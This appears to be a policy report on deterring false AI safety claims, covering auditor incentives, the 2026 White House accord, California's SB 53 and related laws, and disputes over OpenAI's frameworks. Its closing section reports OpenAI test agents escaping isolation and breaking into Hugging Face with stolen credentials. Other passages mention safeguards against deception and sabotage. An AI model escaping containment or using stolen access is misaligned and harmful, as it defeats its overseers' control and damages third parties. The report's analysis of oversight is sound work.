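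A good-faith defence protects developers from penalties for honest mistakes. Suppose a developer is 90% sure its model is safe, and the expected penalty for a false claim is $100 million. Sincerely claiming that the model is safe would cost the developer an average of $10 million in penalties without the defence, and nothing with it.

But the defence can also make ignorance valuable. Suppose all the developers claiming that their models are safe are 90% sure but have not tested them, so each claim is worth $90 million. If one of them tests its model without the audience knowing, it has a 10% chance of finding that the model is unsafe, and it could then no longer make the claim in good faith. Even if the test were free, the developer would therefore lose $9 million on average by running it.

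Punitive damages in American product cases create a similar incentive, because they usually depend on what the manufacturer knew. In Taylor's example, tests cost 10 and have a 25% chance of cutting the cost of accidents from 300 to 100, which would save the firm 50 on average in compensation. But the tests also create documents that raise the chance of paying 100 in punitive damages from zero to 50%, which adds an expected cost of 50. The firm expects to lose 10 overall by testing, so it does not test.

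In one of Taylor's cases, an engineer at the farm machinery company Deere had written a memo describing how a harvester could cut off a finger, and called this a "remote possibility". The court held that the jury could infer from the memo alone that Deere knew of the danger. It set punitive damages at $28 million, 43 times the compensation. Taylor suggests that such awards may deter engineers from looking for remote dangers, and proposes a legal privilege to keep safety analyses out of claims for punitive damages.

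Taylor's evidence is mostly anecdotal and does not measure how many tests firms skipped. Courts have awarded punitive damages for inadequate testing, so avoiding tests does not always protect a firm. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports a related problem in insurance against cyberattacks, where companies hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It recommends letting AI companies report incidents anonymously to a government database.

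#### Penalties for untested claims

Corts (2013) studies firms that must pay to learn the quality of their own products. It compares a penalty for false claims with a penalty for untested claims, including those that turn out to be true. A firm that believes its product is probably good may make a claim without testing the product, which Corts calls a "speculative claim". The more confident the firm is, the less a penalty for false claims deters it, but a penalty for untested claims applies however confident it is.

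Let γ be the probability that a developer's model is safe, and suppose the audience believes every claim. Testing is better than a speculative claim if the test costs no more than

(1 − γ)(P − V) + U,

where P is the expected penalty for a false claim, U is the expected penalty for an untested one, and V is the gain from being believed. The test must also cost less than γV, or the developer would rather say nothing. The table shows the most that a developer would pay for a test when V is $100 million, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

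| Chance that the model is safe (γ) | P = 100, U = 0 | P = 300, U = 0 | P = 100, U = 20 | P = 0, U = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 90% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| 99% | 0 | 2 | 20 | 99 |

An expected penalty of $100 million for false claims stops every developer that knows its model is unsafe from lying, but does not persuade any uncertain developer to test. To make a developer that is 99% confident pay for a $20 million test, the expected penalty for false claims would have to be $2.1 billion. An extra $20 million penalty for untested claims has the same effect. The regulator may also find it easier to establish that a claim was untested than that it was false, because a company's records can show whether it ran a test even when nobody can be sure that the model is safe.

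Canada's Competition Act bans false claims and, separately, performance claims that lack an "adequate and proper test". In 2006, the Competition Tribunal refused to apply the testing rule in one case because the government had offered essentially no evidence to justify the limit on free speech. The tribunal upheld the rule in a 2008 case in which Corts gave expert evidence for the government. The US Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for objective claims before making them, but it may consider tests done afterwards, which weakens the incentive to test first.

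The exemption in California's law could work in a similar way, because it covers only statements that were both sincere and reasonable. A court could decide that calling a model safe without testing it was unreasonable. The law would then protect a developer whose careful tests missed a danger, but not one that avoided testing.

More testing is not always better. *Finite Optimal Penalties for False Advertising* (Corts, 2014) shows that society may do best when confident firms make speculative claims without testing them, in which case the best penalty is finite. Suppose a test costs $30 million and has a 10% chance of revealing that a model is unsafe. If stopping an unsafe model would prevent $200 million of harm, the test prevents $20 million of harm on average, which is less than it costs. The audience would do better to accept the untested claim and allow for a 10% chance that it is false.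 If stopping an unsafe model would prevent $1 billion of harm, the test prevents $100 million on average and is worth running. The argument for tolerating untested claims is therefore weakest for the most dangerous capabilities.

A duty to test also needs a definition of adequate testing. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Taylor describes an experiment from the early 1960s in which six countries ranked 24 wall coverings by flammability, each using its own standard test. One material ranked safest in Germany and most dangerous in Denmark. AI developers that can choose their own tests could exploit similar disagreements between tests, which is one reason for auditors to use outside standards.

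### What companies did when lawsuits became less likely

The threat of shareholder lawsuits over false statements gives companies a reason to say less, but if shareholders can also sue over concealed bad news, companies have a reason to say more. American courts have several times made such lawsuits harder to bring against some companies but not others, which lets researchers estimate the overall effect on disclosure.

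In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges could not sue for securities fraud in American courts. The ruling greatly reduced what some foreign companies might have to pay, without changing what counted as fraud. It removed about $7 billion of the estimated $9 billion in damages that the French company Vivendi had faced.

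In *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure*, Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019) compared companies listed both in the United States and abroad that the *Morrison* ruling affected to different degrees. They found that voluntary disclosure of both good and bad news fell after the ruling. Companies with more of their trading on foreign exchanges, which had gained the most protection, cut back more on issuing forecasts.

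An earlier ruling had a similar effect. In 1999, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states decided that shareholders had to show "deliberate" recklessness, a stricter standard than elsewhere. The number of class actions fell by 50% more there than in other regions. American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) summarizes a study by Houston, Lin and colleagues, which compared 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies elsewhere over the four years before and after the ruling. The two groups had been about equally likely to publish earnings forecasts, but afterwards the protected companies were about 6% less likely to. Three years after the ruling, they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 for the others. When the Supreme Court made the standard more uniform in 2007,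 the protected companies became more likely to publish forecasts again, which makes it less likely that an unrelated regional trend explains the results.

Lei, Shu and Thomas studied ESG reports before and after *Morrison*, comparing foreign companies that also had shares listed in the United States with those that did not. The ruling weakened the threat of lawsuits against the companies it protected, and this made them less likely to publish a report or to pay for outside assurance of what they reported. Those that did publish used more optimistic language.

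However, some evidence suggests that lawsuits can discourage disclosure. *The Risks of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) describes a study of securities fraud class actions, in which companies that had disclosed more through press releases and conference calls were more likely to do badly in court. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies disclosed less after shareholders had sued them. These results are compatible with the earlier findings if the general threat of lawsuits encourages disclosure, but managers who have been through a lawsuit conclude that even sincere statements are dangerous. Companies that get sued may also differ from others in ways that affect how much they disclose, so the studies of court rulings are better evidence about the effect of the law.

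These results from securities law may not carry over to a ban that covers only false statements. Shareholders can also sue over misleading omissions, and a company that hides poor earnings usually has to report them within months. An AI developer that hides a failed safety test may face neither a lawsuit for the omission nor a deadline for reporting the result. The evidence therefore better supports punishing misleading silence than expecting a ban on false statements alone to make developers more open.

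## Whether auditors report the truth

A penalty that depends on an audit is only as reliable as the auditor's report. Readers of the report usually don't know what the auditor actually found, and the auditor may gain more from a favourable report than from an accurate one. In many industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor.

### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's model is unsafe, and expects the developer to hire someone else next year if it says so. Let G be the fees that the auditor would lose by reporting honestly, *e* the probability that someone exposes a false report, and L what the auditor would then lose in fines, damages and other business. An auditor that cares only about money reports honestly if

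*e*L ≥ G.

The condition for an auditor's honesty is the same as for the developer's, except that G is now the auditor's fees from the client rather than the gain from being believed. If an audit costs $2 million a year and the auditor expects to keep the client for five years, G is $10 million. If one false report in ten is exposed, L, the loss from exposure, has to be at least $100 million. An auditor with ten such clients would lose about that much if exposure put it out of business. An auditor with only one would lose $10 million, a tenth of what is needed. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, argued on these grounds that large accounting firms should be more honest than small ones.

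Arthur Andersen's size did not keep it honest about Enron's accounts. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing, while Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion. Five more years of fees at that rate would have come to $260 million, so a 3% chance of losing even one year's revenue should have been enough to keep the firm honest. One likely explanation is that the partners who handled Enron owed much of their pay and standing to that client, whereas all the firm's partners shared the loss from exposure. The expected penalty has to outweigh the gain from a false report for the people who write it, and it may not do so even when it easily outweighs the gain for their employer.

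The developer can also raise G, for example by offering the auditor a consulting contract. In the running example, suppose the fine is $400 million, and a lying developer loses both that and its $100 million gain if the auditor's report is adverse or if a false report is exposed. If one false report in ten is exposed, the developer would pay up to $450 million for a clean report. To deter an auditor that could collect all of that, the loss on exposure would have to be $4.5 billion, which no AI auditor could pay. A larger fine for the developer makes this worse, because it makes a clean report more valuable. Fines on auditors can therefore offset the pull of ordinary fees, but probably not of a large bribe. Preventing such bribes is a matter for criminal law and for rules about who picks the auditor.

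Choosing its auditor can help an unsafe developer get a clean report even if neither of them lies. Suppose that each of five auditors would mistakenly pass an unsafe model 20% of the time, independently of the others, and that all of them pass safe models. An unsafe developer that has to accept one auditor at random gets a clean report 20% of the time. If it can consult all five confidentially and publish the best result, it gets one 67% of the time. If half of all developers are unsafe, the probability that a developer with a clean report is safe falls from 83% to 60%.

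The law affects L by deciding who can sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who carelessly certified a company's accounts did not owe negligence damages to a lender that relied on the certification, though they could still be liable for fraud. Under a similar rule, a hospital that relied on a careless audit of an AI model might recover nothing from the auditor. Wider liability would raise L, but it would also fall on honest auditors who made mistakes. They might turn away the riskiest clients, or hedge their reports so heavily that readers learned little from them.

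### An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The regulator required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure and report their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

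The experiment covered 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
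- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the technicians'.

Under the existing system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

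The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the existing system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The experiment made the regulator more likely to hear about violations without raising the penalties for pollution. The regulator already reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants responded most.

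A rough calculation shows how much this could change the fine needed to deter false claims. If auditors caught unsafe AI models as often as Gujarat's ordinary auditors reported excessive particulates, they would catch at most 7 in 59, or 12%. At that rate, if every claim were audited before the audience relied on it, so that a liar who was caught also lost the gain, deterring all lying in the running example would take a fine of about $740 million. If reform cut the share of missed lies by 80%, auditors would catch 82% of them, and the fine needed would fall to about $21 million.

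Duflo and colleagues tested the changes mainly as a package, so it is hard to say how much each contributed or whether copying only the cheapest would work.

#### What carries over to AI

Central payment and random assignment should work much the same way for AI, because they reduce G directly. An auditor has little reason to please a client if doing so can't win it next year's contract. A regulator could collect the fees from developers and still leave the auditing to private firms.

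Re-checks carry over less well to AI audits. A second probe in the same chimney measures the same physical quantity as the first. A second AI auditor can similarly repeat 1,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards and compare the success rates. But if two auditors disagree about whether a model gives serious help with weapons, there may be no measurement that settles it. Paying auditors to agree with the re-check could then teach them to predict each other's opinions. It also wouldn't help them find a dangerous ability that the standard tests miss, since both auditors would miss it and still receive the bonus.

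Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign at random, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models and few outsiders can test them properly. Those outsiders often depend on the same developers for access, funding or their next job. Developers would also object to giving trade secrets to a randomly chosen auditor, with more reason than Gujarat's plants had. These are reasons to assign auditors at random from a small, vetted pool, which would keep part of the benefit of fully random assignment.

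### Paying auditors when they find nothing

A government can fail to get better auditors by rewarding them for each unsafe developer they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) shows why, using evolutionary game theory, in which higher-earning strategies spread as others copy them.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Auditors move first and choose high or low quality. High quality costs more than clients will pay, and low-quality auditors never detect unsafe behaviour. Companies see the choice and then decide how carefully to develop their systems. Some are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only when they face a high-quality auditor. The government cannot tell high-quality auditors from low-quality ones, so a flat payment to all of them would change nothing.

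Bounties reward good auditing only until companies respond to it. Suppose, using invented figures, that high quality costs an auditor an extra $1 million, a good auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies, and the government pays $5 million for each one caught. As long as companies ignore auditor quality, a good auditor facing an unsafe company earns an average of $2 million after the extra cost. Once companies learn to behave safely in front of good auditors, a good auditor has no one to catch and loses $1 million. Auditors then go back to low quality, much as an inspector stops checking once everyone is honest.

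Bova recommends "Vigilant Incentives" instead, under which the government pays auditors unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. With a payment of $5 million, a good auditor whose clients behave safely now keeps $4 million. A bad auditor keeps the whole $5 million unless the government discovers what it missed. A good auditor therefore earns more than a bad one only if the government discovers more than one in five of those failures. Bova accepts that the scheme needs a government with a strong capacity to monitor the AI market, but governments often hope private auditors will supply that capacity.

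The need for auditors depends on the level of risk. In the underlying model, skipping safety precautions makes a company faster but may cause a disaster that destroys its prize. If a careless company moves twice as fast and the prize is large, the companies as a group do better with safe development once the risk of disaster exceeds 50%, but competition keeps them careless until the risk reaches about 83%. Good auditors are useful between those two figures. At lower risks, auditors can slow companies down for no benefit, which Bova calls overregulation. But this calculation includes only the companies' own payoffs. If a disaster also hurt other people, auditing would be worthwhile at lower risks.

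In Bova's simulations, private auditors balanced risk and overregulation much better than a government that regulated companies directly under uncertainty. This result assumes that the government can force every company to use an auditor, that companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave, and that a good auditor detects enough to change that decision. These assumptions may not hold. The benefits were also weaker when the AI market had only about ten companies, and the frontier has fewer. Auditors in the model can be lazy, but they never find a danger and agree to hide it. The model therefore supports paying auditors to be vigilant, but it doesn't show that vigilant auditors would refuse a client's money to hide what they find.

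### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how well an honest auditor could have detected a lie by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits on four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), based on how much the auditor had to take on trust from the company.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the report can support | Status in January 2026 |
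|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Greater confidence across systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
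| AAL-4 | The deepest access | Ruling out deception by the company on any matter of real significance | Not yet feasible |

An auditor's access can include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. How much access an auditor needs depends on the audit's scope as well as its level. Companies could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on company premises, or use an AI system to summarize documents that are too secret to share.

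The levels imply that current audits cannot rule out serious deception by the company being audited. If a developer withholds a damaging test result, an honest auditor could still write an AAL-1 report that is accurate about the evidence it saw. An AAL-1 audit may therefore have a low probability of detecting a false statement, even if audits always take place and no one is bribed. A regulator that set its fine as though audits never erred would set it far too low.

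Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check whether a company's claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. An audit limited to the company's claims would reward modest promises. A developer that promised only to "consider" the risk of misuse would pass easily, while one that promised to block 99% of dangerous requests and blocked 98% would fail. An outside standard removes the advantage of promising little and lets readers compare developers whose policies are worded differently. For similar reasons, auditors could define their own measures of success and would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm inside a company that never releases it.

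Under the proposal, each audit finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. Companies change their models and the surrounding software so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Without such a rule, a developer could mislead people without saying anything false, by continuing to cite an accurate report on a model it had since altered.

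The paper recommends disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. On fees, it says only that alternatives which make auditors less dependent on their clients should be "urgently explored". The Gujarat results suggest that this is too cautious, since changing how auditors were paid was part of the package that worked there. Several contributors belong to organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from wider auditing. This is a reason to scrutinize the paper's claim that the industry needs many more auditors, but much less reason to doubt its admission that current audits can't detect serious deception.

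### Who checks the auditors

An outside body can give the auditor a stronger incentive to be honest by raising both *e*, the chance that a false report is exposed, and L, the auditor's loss if it is. Suppose a board re-examines one audit in five, recognizes every false report it re-examines, and then withdraws a licence worth $100 million to the auditor. A false report would cost the auditor $20 million on average, twice the $10 million in fees at stake in the earlier example.

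Brundage and colleagues call for such an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect accounting firms. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. This would reduce honest auditors' liability for mistakes without protecting careless or dishonest ones.

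Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, make a different case for a permanent body. They argue that publishing auditing standards for AI is not enough and can even do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and soon become outdated, while a board could keep revising the methods. They draw on industries such as aviation, nuclear power and accounting, and do not measure what such a board would achieve in AI. Their argument holds only if the board can keep up with developers technically, stay independent of them, and make auditors follow its revisions, since optional revisions would add to the inconsistent standards.

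The bodies that inspect auditors can be compromised too, as the accounting board's history shows. In 2019, the SEC fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because senior staff had used leaked information from the board to learn which audits it planned to inspect, and had revised their work on some of them. An auditor that knows which reports will be inspected can be careless with the rest. Former board employees had brought some of the information with them when they joined KPMG, and waiting periods are meant to slow such moves.

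### The audits that six companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The two-page accord asks for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess whether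 the controls work. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The original accord had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

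Each company therefore appoints its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator, but under the accord the external auditor reports to a committee of the client's board. The four layers include no duty to publish the findings, so a customer or regulator may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

The auditor also assesses only whether a company's controls work, not whether its public claims about safety are true. The companies themselves write the minimum standards for those controls, a month after hiring the people who will assess them. A company with undemanding standards could therefore pass an honest audit. Brundage and colleagues want outside standards to remove this weakness.

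Nothing in the four layers penalizes an auditor for a false report, or a company for misleading its auditor. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, an auditor's expected loss from a false report depends on its reputation, its contract and whatever general law applies.

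Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assurance, points out in the opinion article *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai's firm would benefit from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but the gap is real. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, state what they left out and submit their work to independent review.

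The companies could close part of this gap without waiting for a law. Each could publish its auditor's name, fee, scope and level of access, commit to releasing at least a summary of the findings whatever they are, and let another auditor repeat a random sample of the tests. A company confident in its controls would lose little beyond the cost and some secrecy.

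## Laws and cases on false claims about AI

The White House accord leaves false claims to other laws, and by early December 2026 several of these applied to AI developers. California penalizes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the European Union fines companies that mislead its regulators, and American states can sue under older laws against deceptive business practices. No court had yet ruled that a leading developer lied about the safety of its models. Most completed cases concern much smaller companies that invented or exaggerated what their AI could do.

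### California's ban on misleading safety claims

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

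Catastrophic risk here covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. An invented test score or a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would usually fall outside the ban.

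Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and depends on severity. It applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would violate the act but face no fine under it, though the state might still sue under consumer-protection law, which the act leaves in force.

The act exempts only statements that were both sincere and reasonable, and the text doesn't settle who has to prove this. Fewer false statements will lead to a penalty if the attorney general must prove that a statement was insincere or unreasonable than if the developer must prove that it was sincere and reasonable.

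The act separately penalizes a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and the good-faith exception does not apply to that penalty. A developer that honestly misread its framework might therefore be penalized for not following it, even if the exception protects its claim that it did.

The state has few ways to discover a lie. The risk summaries that large developers publish must describe the role of any outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full versions for five years, which would help an investigation already under way. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act does not assign any agency to inspect the models or check whether these documents are true.

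Insiders are therefore the most likely source of evidence. An employee who works on serious safety risks can report a violation, including a false statement, to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously within the company. The act offers no reward for reporting, whereas the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

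#### How legislators weakened the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions that supporters of the successor bill made to opponents before the final votes. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also added the good-faith exception, removed protections for contractors who report wrongdoing, and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

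The smaller penalty probably mattered less than the loss of the audits. In the running example, even a $10 million fine is too small to make claims informative unless a court counts many violations. An audit that exposed a lie could also have driven away the developer's customers and investors, and no statute limits those losses.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their statements. Ziosi accepts that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents.

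California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The state's first public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due in January 2027, but they will be anonymized, so readers may not learn which companies they concern.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York similarly weakened its RAISE Act. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports.

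New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. With enough funding and access to the models, the office's staff could notice false claims that California would miss.

Illinois went further by requiring the independent audits that California had dropped. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the Illinois bill, SB 315, as the first in the country to require outside auditors to check whether frontier developers keep their own safety commitments. The legislature passed it with support from both parties, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois among the three states that had enacted such laws by October. The audits should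 make false compliance claims easier to catch, but they will help less when a developer's commitments are so modest that it can hardly break them.

The European Union's AI Act concentrates on what companies tell regulators. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Under another provision, a large company that misleads national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems faces a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher.

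The Commission can also check a developer's claims by testing the model itself or appointing independent experts to test it. It can fine a developer for an incomplete answer, so withholding information the Commission has asked for is risky. However, these fines don't apply to misleading interviews or advertisements, which fall under European consumer law. Customers benefit from the rule only if the Commission asks the right questions and publishes or acts on what it learns. The Commission had announced no fines under these powers by early December 2026.

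### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by how dangerous their abilities are. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the dispute that followed.

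OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Under SB 53, breaking the framework would itself be a violation, and misleadingly claiming to have followed it could be another.

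OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had said in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure it. A spokesperson said the company was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

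Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI couldn't be sure the new one lacked autonomy. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

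OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, since safeguards against a model acting on its own matter most when the model can work alone for a long time. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published the interpretation together with the model's results, and a developer that interprets its rules after seeing the results can usually find a reading it satisfies.

The framework's ambiguity would probably help OpenAI more against a charge of falsely claiming compliance than against a charge of breaking the framework. The good-faith exception would protect the claim if OpenAI's reading was sincere and reasonable, but it would not protect OpenAI from a penalty for the violation itself, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

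The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It had announced no finding on the release by early December. Readers therefore can't tell whether the state had cleared OpenAI, was still investigating, or had never looked into the release.

#### A second accusation

In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, the company promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. OpenAI had not published these ratings for the preview of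 GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It had assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that had attracted the most attention since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July.

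This accusation is much easier to check than the first, because anyone can look for the ratings in the published reports. OpenAI could still argue that the law didn't require it to publish them in that form. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the fines would total at most $3 million.

OpenAI's promise was more precise, which made it easier to accuse the company of breaking it. This gives other developers a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, noted that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and then requires them to follow those rules.

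### State lawsuits against OpenAI

Consumer-protection laws cover many claims that SB 53 leaves out, such as a false assurance that a chatbot is suitable for children. They also let state attorneys general demand documents, and the penalties can grow with the number of violations.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the case as apparently the first of its kind. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings and released ChatGPT knowing it was harmful. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and strict liability among the ten counts. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the profits from the alleged misconduct.

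These counts require different proof. For fraudulent misrepresentation, Florida generally has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or made it without knowing whether it was true. For a civil penalty under the state's deceptive-practices law, Florida only has to show that the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. Strict liability for a defective product doesn't require a false statement.

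Eight more states sued in October. They allege that ChatGPT harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

Like Florida's, these cases combine complaints about what OpenAI said with complaints about what its product did. If the states win mainly because the product was harmful, other developers will learn little from the judgments about which safety claims could get them punished. By early December, neither Florida nor the eight states had obtained a ruling on whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

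#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The dispute is about whether OpenAI had taken proper precautions and whether it had misled the public about them.

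SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under the act, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The ban on misleading statements has no such condition, so a false claim about how a company manages catastrophic risk can be illegal even if nobody has been hurt.

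In August, OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, including conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would bring more incidents under the law, but Constantin mentions no change to the penalty for false statements.

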